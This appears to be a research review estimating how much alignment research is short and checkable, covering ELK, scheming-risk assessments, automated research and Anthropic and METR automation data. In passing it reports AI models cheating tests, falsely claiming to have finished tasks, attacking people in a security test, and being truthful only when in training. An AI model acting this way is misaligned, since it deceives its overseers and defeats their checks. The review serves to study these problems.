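In 2021, ARC hoped that by the end of 2022 it would be well on the way to a solution, or at least understand clearly what makes the problem difficult. There is still no solution. The clearest recent result is a negative one, from Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They distinguish truthful answers, which are correct, from honest ones, which match what the model believes. If o is what the model observes and P is the probability it assigns, an answer y to a question about Y is honest when

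P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = y′ | o)

for every other possible answer y′. An honest model can therefore be wrong. In suitable conditions, a sufficiently capable and well-informed model is honest exactly when it is truthful, so rewarding true answers looks like a way to train honesty.

Friedl and colleagues prove that this can fail. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, every model that performs optimally copies the evaluator's judgments. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make them in other situations, giving the honest answer and giving the answer the evaluator would accept earn the same reward throughout training, so a method that depends only on behaviour may produce a model that does either.

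The theorem shows that such training can go wrong, but not how often it will. It applies only to methods that have no preference between equally capable models, so it does not rule out methods that examine a model's internal workings or somehow favour honest models. ARC had already warned in the 2022 contest rules that better data alone would probably not be enough. The theorem also assumes that people and the model share concepts, so it does not cover ontology mismatch.

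Other researchers work on versions of ELK that they can score. *MechELK* (Park et al., 2026) reports finding latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's stated answer was wrong or evasive. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) has a model learn from evaluators of varying reliability, in the hope that it will later answer as if an ideal evaluator were checking. Researchers can measure either method only on questions whose answers they know, but ELK matters most when they don't know the answer.

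ARC has moved to a different problem. A visitor wrote in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) that ELK had made philosophical sense but was hard to turn into experiments on current models. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC describes how the matching sampling principle has since led to a series of concrete technical problems. One way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on many random inputs. The principle is roughly that analysing the network's structure should give an equally good estimate for the same amount of computing. ARC has launched a public contest to improve such estimates for simple random networks. Entries are easy to check because a program can run the network enough times to find the right answer.

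Paul Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) describes the goal of this work. Researchers would explain mechanically why a network does well in training, use the explanation to predict its behaviour elsewhere, and build those predictions into the training objective. Such an explanation might reveal that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training, the same worry that ELK addressed.

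The plan depends on everything a network does having a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely, and on explanations being not much harder to find than the network is to train, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. If the approach fails, he sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. ARC has replaced a problem that had no score with intermediate steps that can be scored. The claim that those steps lead to safer models is still supported only by argument, and Christiano doesn't expect readers to find it obvious.

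### The overall safety assessment

Even if ARC succeeded, someone would still have to combine its results with everything else known about a model. Bowkis and colleagues call the outcome an overall safety assessment, and define it as an estimate of

P(the next AI agent is not scheming | all the evidence)

An estimate of the risk that an agent is scheming can be a formal safety case, a risk report or one expert's judgement. The estimate has to be calibrated, which means that among many agents assessed as having a 2% risk, about 2% should turn out to be scheming. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of agents helps to assess the next, so mistakes can build up. If every assessment had a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, there would be only about a 60% chance that ten in a row were all right.

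An assessor first has to judge how well each proxy reflects the property that matters. For example, Chen and colleagues' best method for reducing deception worked much better on benchmarks than in simulated conversations. An assessor who knew both results would still have to decide what they imply for a more capable model doing real work, and would probably never learn the right answer. Expert agreement is a poor guide in such cases. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that 19th-century physicists widely believed carried light waves. They gave up the idea after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905.

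### Ten papers that share one assumption

The assessor then has to combine the evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. All ten assume that a model's behaviour is best understood as the persona it adopted in training. Experts still disagree about how much personas explain, as the research on emergent misalignment shows.

Some invented numbers show how much a shared assumption matters. Suppose that the agent has a 20% chance of scheming before anyone reads the papers. Each paper reports a test that a safe agent always passes. A scheming agent passes half the time if the paper's assumption is right, and always passes if it is wrong. Each assumption has a 10% chance of being wrong. If L is the chance that a scheming agent passes all ten tests, the chance of scheming after ten passes is

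0.2L / (0.2L + 0.8)

If the papers rest on ten separate assumptions, a scheming agent passes each test with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Then L = 0.55^10, or about 0.0025, and the risk falls to 0.06%. If they all share one assumption, L = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5^10, or about 0.101, and the risk falls only to 2.5%. The risk is about 39 times higher in the second case, even though each paper is equally reliable in both.

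More papers of the same kind hardly help. Even a thousand of them could not bring the risk below 2.4%, because the assumption they share might still be wrong. One study that lowered the chance of the assumption being wrong from 10% to 1% would cut the risk to about 0.3%. Someone who knows about the shared assumption can choose a much more useful next experiment, but many shared assumptions are hard to notice.

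Errors may be correlated because agents share weights and training data, human reviewers share biases, or studies share methods. Checking papers in pairs can miss a dependency that appears only across a larger group. The correlations can also change suddenly. If a new agent learned to influence its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would be wrong at the same time.

Using fewer papers makes the calculation simpler, but then we have to trust someone to choose the right ones. One reader of the summary by Bowkis and colleagues compared the problem to pricing mortgage-backed investments before 2008. Analysts had estimated correlations from a period when house prices only rose, so their models worked until prices fell, and better arithmetic would not have fixed the gap in the data.

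### Automating the measurable work first

Carlsmith thinks there is a real chance of automating this kind of research safely, though failure is also plausible. He proposes automating empirical alignment research first, because experiments can show whether the work is good, and then using a huge amount of it to help automate conceptual research. For example, agents could study which kinds of training carry over from questions people can check to questions they can't.

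One commenter objected that experiments depend on conceptual judgement too. The commenter had found two published figures for how long certain brain chemicals take to be reabsorbed, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating the experiments would only confirm both figures. The likely explanation was that one experiment had instead measured how quickly the chemical clears the gap between cells. Carlsmith replied that an experiment could test this explanation once somebody had suggested it. He classes research by how people can evaluate it, whatever kind of thinking produced it. By that standard even relativity isn't conceptual research, since it made testable predictions.

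The commenter's follow-up, which is harder to answer, is that people can usually check an idea that an AI says a paper is missing, but can't check a report that nothing is missing. Carlsmith's best reply is that companies face the same difficulty when they use AI to find better model designs, and have strong commercial reasons to solve it. Their solutions should help with alignment research as well. But an oversight is more serious in safety work, because a team that misses an idea may approve a dangerous model, whereas a company that misses a better design loses some money.

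Leike accepts that most alignment research isn't very crisp and that judging it takes research taste. He sees better methods of supervision as a way forward, but his *Alignment is not solved* (2026) reports that Anthropic's oversight researchers spent much of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks without getting far. Their best guess is that the fuzzy tasks they have answers for don't benefit from extra reasoning.

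Leike nevertheless thinks automation can go ahead. Researchers could write a scoring guide and revise it until agents struggle to game it. They could also train models on examples of good taste, or let agents try many ideas and repeat the most interesting results. Repetition would rule out luck and some bugs, but it wouldn't test a shared assumption, just as it doesn't with the ten papers. Scoring guides also have a mixed record, since agents in the weak-to-strong experiment found tricks that none of the researchers had predicted.

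Leike's strongest argument is that people don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. They need an AI that is about as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. Experts can still read and understand work at that level, which makes the first handover much easier to check. But that AI would then have to assess successors more capable than itself, and it would face the same problem of proxies and correlated evidence.

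### Errors that nobody notices

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that people would catch the important mistakes even at the first handover. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that people rarely would. An agent might name a file `scheming_test.py`, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents can produce so much work that reviewers have to rush.

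The available figures on agents' mistakes don't show how many go unnoticed. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These rates show that the models were unreliable, but they can't include errors that every reviewer missed.

Another reader of the summary by Bowkis and colleagues has a good reply, which is that people won't take AI research at face value. This reader expects researchers to notice some poor work and become wary of the rest. Millions of AI-written papers might then change researchers' minds only as much as thousands of human-written ones would. The main harm would be wasted effort, with less danger of false confidence.

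With the same invented numbers, this reply works for ten papers but not for 100. Suppose a wary reader treats each clean result as only 1.1 times as likely from a safe agent as from a scheming one. After ten papers with the shared assumption, this reader puts the risk at 8.8%, which is more cautious than the correct 2.5%. After 100 papers, the reader's estimate is 0.002%, although the correct figure is still 2.4%. Trusting every paper less therefore only delays overconfidence. To prevent it, the reader would also have to limit how much any number of similar papers can prove.

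Jacob Pfau, one of the paper's co-authors, made the related argument in a reply to Leike's essay that fuzzy judgements run through every long task that looks crisp. An agent that writes a codebase also decides how to structure it, what to plot and which patterns to mention. Nobody can isolate these judgements to check them, and there are too many to check them all. Human scientists can correct errors in these judgements because different groups make different errors, but closely related models may all make the same one.

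Leike replied that people will keep evaluating the important results for some time, and can tell agents to avoid the shared errors they find. Leike also thinks that most of the small judgements don't matter much. This is probably true, but it is hard to know beforehand which ones do. Even the layout of a prompt can determine whether a misaligned model shows its misalignment. Researchers can rerun an experiment with a different layout, but only if they suspect that the layout matters.

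Pfau also worries about agents whose judgement becomes better than people's. An agent that had produced hundreds of papers might judge what is worth trying in ways it couldn't explain. Its supervisors would then have to either follow advice they couldn't evaluate or give up much of the benefit of automation.

Part of the problem may be easier to supervise than this suggests. Another commenter, who works on testing physical AI systems, noted that engineers can list the situations that matter and measure how many a set of tests covers. Each new failure then becomes an ordinary test. This replaces one large judgement with many smaller ones, though it can't prove that the list is complete or that the tests measure the right property.

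### Claims that are unsafe to test

Most sciences eventually discover their mistakes by trying things out. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), a note for colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, Charlie Griffin argues that alignment may not be able to do this. Griffin writes that researchers often have to choose between direct feedback and safe feedback. For example, giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works but may kill them. Testing it in a dish is safe but may not predict its effect in patients.

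The most direct test of an alignment method for superintelligence would be to deploy a superintelligence aligned with that method and see whether it causes a catastrophe. Safe substitutes, such as asking experts whether the research looks good, may not measure what matters. Capabilities research has many options between these extremes. A developer could train a model to make money in a simulated market, then in a real one, and finally by running a company. Each step gives more direct feedback and risks larger losses, but a company can survive many of them and try again. Griffin concludes that automated alignment research could fall behind capabilities research even if alignment is solvable in principle.

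The best reply is that models improve gradually. A commenter on Griffin's note pointed out that companies now release models more often, so each is only a little more capable than the one before. Failures in today's models would then be fairly reliable evidence about the next ones. For example, when Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a security test, researchers could recreate the situation and study it. Griffin lists how gradually models improve as one of the questions that may decide the whole disagreement.

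Christiano partly supports the gradual view, and sees little conceptual difference between a model that hacks a website to earn reward and one that would try to take over a government. But developers may not learn how to fix a problem by watching it get worse. Penalising bad behaviour could also train a model merely to avoid penalties, and that model would pass the same tests as a safe one. Christiano estimates a 20 to 30% chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman.

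These warnings come from researchers with ties to one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate groups would be. Pfau co-wrote the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, Griffin contributed substantially to its content, and all of them thank or cite one another.

### Tests of AI research judgement

Much of this dispute depends on how good AI models' research judgement already is. According to Leike, Claude models since Claude 3.7 Sonnet have passed the brainstorming interview that Anthropic's alignment team gives to job candidates. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude's score in a comparison based on choosing the next research step rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

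Comparing next steps can produce many data points quickly, which makes it useful for tracking progress. With about 110 comparisons at each date, a 13-point rise would be just large enough to be statistically significant. But the test is narrow because each choice comes within an existing project, so a model could choose good next steps in a project that wasn't worth starting.

Such choices are also hard to grade. Researchers have usually taken only one of the two possible steps, so nobody knows how the other would have turned out. Someone has to judge which looks better, which is itself a fuzzy task. Kirgis and colleagues tested whole projects instead, and both of their agent's papers were rejected. The two results are compatible, since a model can be good at single steps and still fail to abandon an approach that isn't working.

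### ELK and safety assessments on the five sorting questions

Karnofsky's 20 to 30 hours is a reasonable estimate for one ELK proposal, but nobody can sensibly estimate the time needed for a solution, since nearly five years have passed without one. A safety assessment takes as long as the assessors have before they must decide, and more time would usually let them find more evidence.

A breaker may refute a strategy for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) within hours. If the strategy survives, no one can confirm it as conclusively until it is used on a model that knows more than its supervisors, and perhaps not even then. Researchers may learn that a safety assessment was too optimistic only after the model has done serious damage.

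Experts check the work in both cases, mostly by argument. A proof checker can confirm a theorem such as the one by Friedl and colleagues, and a program can score ARC's estimates, but neither can establish whether the theorem's assumptions or the estimates are relevant to real models.

Nobody knows how often experts get these judgements wrong. Bowkis and colleagues suggest measuring this on problems with known answers. Researchers could give non-experts a question that only specialists can judge, or ask agents to continue completed projects whose results they haven't seen. They could also hide errors in a collection of papers and see whether reviewers find them, as auditors do with planted behaviours. The error rates might differ on questions that no expert can answer.

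A model's good behavior doesn't confirm an assessment that it has a 2% risk of failure, since a model with a 10% risk would usually behave well too. Even if 30 assessed models had no known failures, that would only rule out an average risk above about 10%, at 95% confidence, assuming someone would have noticed every failure.

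## How much of the field's output is short, checkable work

Most published alignment papers report experiments that a program or a judge model can score. But each paper involves many tasks, and only some of them are short. Researchers probably spend less than half their time on tasks that are both short and quick to check.

The share of the field's output that is short, checkable work depends on how output is measured. A count of papers gives a three-week ablation study the same weight as a theory that took two years. A count of people includes staff at AI companies who publish little. Hours come closest to measuring how much work AI agents could take over. Weighting work by importance would put most of the weight on the few judgements that determine whether a model is safe, however little time they take.

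### Safety papers at three conferences

In July 2026, researchers published a classification of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by the machine-learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four classes: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers (4.2%) in the safety class and assigned each to one of 17 areas.

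| Area | Papers | What usually does the checking |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | Label scores, or a change in the model's output when researchers alter a feature |
| Alignment training | 457 | Benchmark scores before and after training |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | Accuracy under attack |
| Red-teaming | 286 | A judge model's verdicts |
| Safeguards | 199 | The share of attacks blocked and of harmless requests refused |
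| Scalable oversight | 164 | Accuracy on questions with known answers, or a proof |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | Scores on set tasks |
| Monitoring | 53 | The share of known misbehaviour caught |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | Outcomes in simulations, or a proof |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | Behaviour in constructed scenarios |
| Agent foundations | 27 | Argument and proof |
| Six others | 53 | Varies |

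Seven of these areas consist mainly of experiments that produce a score: interpretability, alignment training, robustness, red-teaming, safeguards, capability evaluations and monitoring. Together they have 2,005 papers, or 86% of the total. Agent foundations, the attempt to work out from first principles what an agent is and how it should reason, has about 1%.

The 86% figure is sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. Many papers on scalable oversight (how people can supervise models on tasks they can't easily judge) are also experiments. Adding that area, along with scheming, control (limiting the damage a misaligned model could do) and model organisms, raises the share to 95%. But an abstract about interpretability or alignment training can also describe a theorem. If a fifth of the papers in the original seven areas were mainly theoretical, the share would fall to 69%.

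The choice of classes matters less. Chen and colleagues treated hallucination as an alignment failure, but the classifier had a separate class for truthfulness, so some papers on hallucination are probably missing from the 2,328. Those papers also mostly use benchmarks, so including them would probably raise the share.

Safety papers made up 0.3% of the papers accepted in 2019 and 8.3% of those accepted so far in 2026. Three-quarters of the safety papers date from the last two years, so the breakdown mostly reflects recent work even though it covers eight years.

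### Why 86% of papers is not 86% of tasks

A paper counts toward the 86% if its main result came from a scored experiment. The insecure-code study would count, although the team found the effect by accident and researchers are still looking for an explanation. Classifying papers from their abstracts alone can't show how long the researchers spent choosing the question, or how many failed experiments came before the published one.

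Conferences also select for this kind of work, even if no one is biased against theory. The three conferences accept between 20% and 30% of submissions, and a reviewer with a few hours can judge a table of results more easily than a new way of thinking about a problem.

The classification also leaves out work that never goes to a conference. The Alignment Research Center published its report on eliciting latent knowledge as an online document, and AI companies put much of their alignment research on their own websites. The classification includes only nine papers on control and five on model organisms over eight years, though both are active areas.

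The people who write conference papers on safety are also not typical of those usually called alignment researchers. Most of these papers now come from outside the organisations set up to do safety research. The classification project looked for links to a list of safety organisations and funders, such as an affiliation or an acknowledgment. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had one, compared with 150 of the 954 papers it could check from 2026, or 16%. The project estimates that it missed about a tenth of such links, too few to change the result much.

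### Seventy-four research agendas

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey by the consultancy Arb Research, includes blog posts and preprints. It sorts the field into research agendas, loose clusters of people with similar methods or aims, and lists the year's notable outputs for each. According to the review's *Methodology*, the team collected papers from several sources and every post on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical alignment research. A language model filtered the links before people went through them by hand.

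Each entry includes a "general approach", but this label is not much use for separating checkable work from the rest. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Safeguards (inference-time auxiliaries)* gives engineering as the approach, and Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* gives cognitive. Researchers in both areas can test their methods by experiment, for example by counting how many attacks a filter stops or how many hidden goals a probe detects. The review's broader groups work better. Adding up the outputs listed under its 74 agendas gives this tally:

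| Group | Agendas | Outputs | Share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, steering and controlling models without looking inside them | 25 | 222 | 29% |
| Studying a model's internal workings | 14 | 202 | 26% |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | 12 | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | 9 | 65 | 8% |
| Several AIs, or several groups of people | 6 | 62 | 8% |
| Using AI to solve alignment | 5 | 25 | 3% |
| Designs meant to be safe from the start | 3 | 13 | 2% |

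The top three groups are mostly experimental and contain 607 of the 772 outputs, or 79%. Red-teaming is the largest single agenda, with 57 outputs. Sparse coding, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, is next with 44.

These figures are close to the conference ones, but theory has a larger share here, with 8% of the outputs and 12% of the agendas. Its larger share of agendas than of outputs suggests many small theoretical programmes that each publish little. The review also lists 22 outputs on control from a single year, more than twice the number of control papers the three conferences accepted in eight years.

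The tally is rough because a paper can appear under more than one agenda and the team spent only about two hours on each entry. One company, AE Studio, pointed out that the titles given for its three outputs didn't exist, although the links were correct.

The team admits a more serious problem. It tried to include early and unclear work but mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that somebody can already write a paper about. If the review found all the experimental work but only a third of everything else, the true number of other outputs would be 495 instead of 165, and the experimental share would be 55% instead of 79%.

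The conference count has the same bias, so the agreement between 86% and 79% is weaker evidence than it looks. Both methods find work by looking for documents, so they miss work that doesn't produce one, such as a year spent trying and failing to make an idea precise.

### Counting people

The Shallow Review says that more than 500 full-time staff "in some sense" work on iterative alignment. This is the everyday work of adjusting a model's behaviour by training it on its outputs, which most AI companies give to their post-training teams. Chen and colleagues' agents did the same kind of work when they trained away measured failures. The two agendas named after iterative alignment have 18 outputs, or 2% of the total.

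Iterative alignment's share of the field's people is many times larger than its share of publications. A 2025 estimate put the number of AI safety researchers worldwide at about 1,250. If that figure includes the 500 people working on iterative alignment, they make up 40% of the field. If it includes none of them, the field has 1,750 people and their share is 29%. Any count of publications therefore leaves out most of what may be the field's largest group of workers, whose work has unusually fast feedback.

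By contrast, counting outputs understates the share of theorists if they publish less often than experimenters, which may well be the case. If people outside the three experimental groups produce half as many outputs each, the 79% of outputs corresponds to about 65% of people. If they publish at the same rate and the 500 are in addition to the 1,250, about 85% of people work in mainly experimental areas. The difference depends partly on whether training a commercial model to be helpful and polite counts as alignment research.

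The number of papers is also growing much faster than the number of people in the field. The Shallow Review team estimates that the field is growing by around 20% a year, while the number of safety papers at the three conferences doubled between 2024 and 2025. Researchers may each be writing more papers, and outsiders are certainly writing more. Either way, counting papers gives increasing weight to work that is quick to publish.

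### What researchers do with their hours

Researchers in experimental areas spend only part of their time on experiments. In a hypothetical project of 480 hours, or 12 weeks, a researcher might spend 90 hours reading and choosing a question, 150 writing code, 60 running and scoring experiments, 80 deciding what the results mean and what to try next, and 100 writing the paper. The short, checkable work is the code and the experiments, which take 210 hours, or 44% of the total.

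Real projects vary a lot. Some coding time goes on fuzzy decisions, such as where to set the cut-off for a misaligned answer, while some writing time goes on figures and references that anyone can check. A range from a third to two-thirds seems reasonable. If a is the share of working time in experimental areas and s is the short, checkable share of that time, then the short, checkable share of all hours is

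h = a × s

and the figures above give values between 0.65 × 1/3 ≈ 22% and 0.85 × 2/3 ≈ 57%. This leaves out the checkable hours in theoretical work, such as having a proof checker go through a finished proof, but they would add little.

Interviews support the division between engineering and judgement, but they don't measure how much of the field's output is short, checkable work. For *Automation of AI R&D*, an Epoch AI report, Owen (2024) interviewed AI researchers about their work. They thought engineering tasks were easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and most expected that AI systems able to solve the engineering tests of the time would speed up research considerably. The interviewees were AI researchers in general, so alignment researchers might divide their time differently.

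Numbers that people report about their own work can also be unreliable. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic had used a survey of how its staff use AI models. METR concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such surveys. A researcher may remember a week as mostly coding even if much of it went to deciding what to code.

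In June 2026, Epoch AI published a list of more than sixty tasks that make up AI research at a leading company, in six categories that follow the research cycle. The "Run" category, for example, includes watching a training run and catching problems as they emerge. The entries in O*NET, the standard American database of occupations, are too broad to help here. One of its tasks for computer scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software.

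The share of checkable tasks on a list depends on how finely the list divides the work. If it has twenty entries for checkable coding tasks and one for choosing a research question, over 95% of its entries are checkable, even if choosing the question takes half the year. Epoch AI made its list because it was worried about "streetlighting", or extrapolating from whatever is easiest to measure. It tried to split a task wherever AI might automate its parts at very different times, and it divided work that depends on research taste more finely. That is sensible for tracking automation, but it means the share of entries that are checkable can't be used as a share of hours.

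Any figure for human hours will also go out of date quickly. Suppose AI agents take over most of the coding and running in the invented project, cutting the researcher's time on those tasks from 210 hours to 50. The project now takes the researcher 320 hours, and only 16% of that time goes to short, checkable work, although the same amount of that work still gets done. Researchers' diaries would show less time spent on such work even as agents did more of it.

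### Ought's collection of alignment tasks

In 2022, the nonprofit Ought tried to find out what alignment research consists of by running the *Prize for Alignment Research Tasks*, which offered between $200 and $2,000 for each task accepted into a public dataset. Ought was building Elicit, an AI research assistant, and wanted to know what it should do. Ought also hoped to make progress on a disagreement. Jan Leike and Paul Christiano thought AI could help substantially with alignment research, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, a pessimistic early writer on AI risk, thought any system able to do so would already be dangerous. Ought suspected they might be imagining different tasks.

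A submission had four main parts:

1. The context: who needs the task done, and why.
2. The type of input, such as a paper and a researcher's question about it.
3. The type of output, such as an answer.
4. Between 2 and 20 worked examples.

A submission could also exclude certain information. In one of Ought's own examples, the system has to suggest new ideas for eliciting latent knowledge and criticise them without seeing the results of the prize contest. Another example is the question of why a paper penalised a model for drifting from its starting point during training.

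Ought also listed 21 ideas for further tasks, and they give a very different impression of the field than the conference papers do. They include naming a concept, finding ways a plan could fail, condensing a conversation into notes, and reconciling conflicting evidence. A skilled person could do most of them in minutes or hours, but almost none has an answer that a program could check. The clearest exception is writing a comment that gets many upvotes on the forum LessWrong. The votes provide a score, but they measure what readers like rather than what is true.

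Most of the work in the field's papers looks checkable and most of Ought's tasks do not, but neither is a fair sample. Ought preferred tasks that would help alignment more than AI research in general, and gave turning a rough proposal into experiment code as an example of a task that helps both. That preference disfavors the tasks that are easiest to check. Ought's list is still good evidence that many short tasks arise between experiments and that few of them come with a test.

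One reader proposed training a model to spot hidden errors in past writing on alignment. The reader argued that a single real discovery could change the field, so it would be worth going through thousands of false alarms to find it. If one warning in a thousand is real and an expert needs 15 minutes to judge each, a discovery takes 250 hours of checking, or more than six working weeks. The task as a whole is therefore neither short nor quick to check, even though the model does its part in seconds.

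### Fifteen thousand tasks at Anthropic

Anthropic has far more data on its own work than Ought could collect from volunteers. In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes measuring how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. This work found that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development.

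*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), by the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic rated the automation of its model-development work. Anthropic sampled internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and extracted about 15,000 tasks. It sorted them under 542 headings at different levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the automation on a 0-to-5 scale that Epoch AI devised for its own list.

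At level 0, AI plays no part. At level 4, it does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises, and at level 5 it needs no human involvement. In August, Claude did not reach level 5 on any of the work that Anthropic measured. It led 26% of that work, up from under 1% in February, and more than 90% was at least a collaboration between people and AI.

If people hand over a task once they can specify it and check the result, 26% is a rough estimate of how much of the company's work can now be specified and checked. That estimate would be too high if people also let Claude lead fuzzy tasks and accept plausible results, and too low if they keep checkable tasks for themselves out of habit. The 90% figure only shows that AI takes part in nearly all of the work.

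The ratings have two weaknesses relevant here. A Claude model judged the part Claude played. The sample also came from written records, so it probably misses slow, uncheckable parts of research, such as an afternoon spent thinking or a corridor conversation that ended a project.

The 26% covers the development of AI models, not alignment research specifically. IT之家 lists safety research separately only in the measure of computing power. Anthropic warns against reading that measure as a share of effort, because safety research usually needs far less computing power than training a frontier model. The alignment figure could be higher, since many alignment experiments use small models and give results within hours. It could also be lower, because alignment has more questions where approval doesn't show that an answer is correct.

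People look at very little of the agents' work, according to Anthropic's data on oversight. Automatic monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, go to human reviewers. The monitors are meant to catch dangerous actions, so a transcript in which an agent used the wrong test questions without saying so would probably not be among the 50.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

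In November 2026, METR, an outside group, reported on whether this AI involvement was speeding Anthropic up. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

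The public evidence for the estimate is an index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. METR got between 1.1 and 2.9 times when it analyzed the data in other reasonable ways, and 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

The qualification "well-specified" is important. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far the result extends to messier work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year ago, which makes it sound as if all of the work had sped up that much. METR measured progress in the part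 of AI research that is easiest to measure, so we can infer little from its result about whether anyone is getting faster at judging if a model is honest.

There is also a puzzle in setting the two sets of figures side by side. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no human time at all and nothing else changed, research would go only 1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. Reaching a factor of two would require the other 74% to go about 1.5 times as fast as well. That is plausible, since people and AI collaborate on most of it, but it means that much of the speed-up would have to come from work that people still lead. (Progress on benchmarks is not the same as speed of work, so the comparison is loose.)

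Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that the full case is stronger than the public one. METR reports seeing no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. Readers would need that analysis to look for signs that slow, uncheckable work was starting to hold everything else up.

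METR's assessment also shows a problem with counting outputs, because the conference classification would count it as zero. The assessment took roughly 1,100 hours of skilled work, no program could mark it, and its conclusion rests on weighing mixed evidence.

### Four ranges

Counting by importance gives the least certain answer. Ought made the basic point with round numbers: if 70% of alignment is easy to automate and 30% can't be automated at all, the 30% is still a bottleneck. If a share h of the hours becomes k times as fast, the whole field speeds up by a factor of

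1 / (1 − h + h/k)

If the easy part takes 70% of the hours (h = 0.7), even automating it instantly would speed up the work by a factor of only 3.3. With the rougher range given above, 22 to 57% of hours, the maximum speedup is between about 1.3 and 2.3. These limits assume that quick experiments can't replace slow thought, though Wen and colleagues suspect that to some extent they can.

A safety assessment needs correct experiments and a correct judgement of what they imply, and it is worthless if either is missing. In that sense, each accounts for all of the assessment's value, so shares of importance don't have to add up to 100%. Whether another thousand experiments or one better judgement would improve the assessment more at present depends on whether the existing experiments share an untested assumption.

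| What is counted | Estimated share | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Papers whose main result is a scored experiment | 70 to 95% | How many papers in experimental areas are really theory. With unpublished work included, the share could be as low as 55% |
| People who work mainly in experimental areas | 65 to 85% | Whether post-training staff at AI companies count as alignment researchers |
| Researchers' hours on tasks that are short and quick to check | 20 to 60% | How researchers divide their time within a project, and how fast agents are taking over the checkable part |
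| Importance | From almost none to more than half | Whether large numbers of cheap experiments can settle the questions that now depend on judgement |
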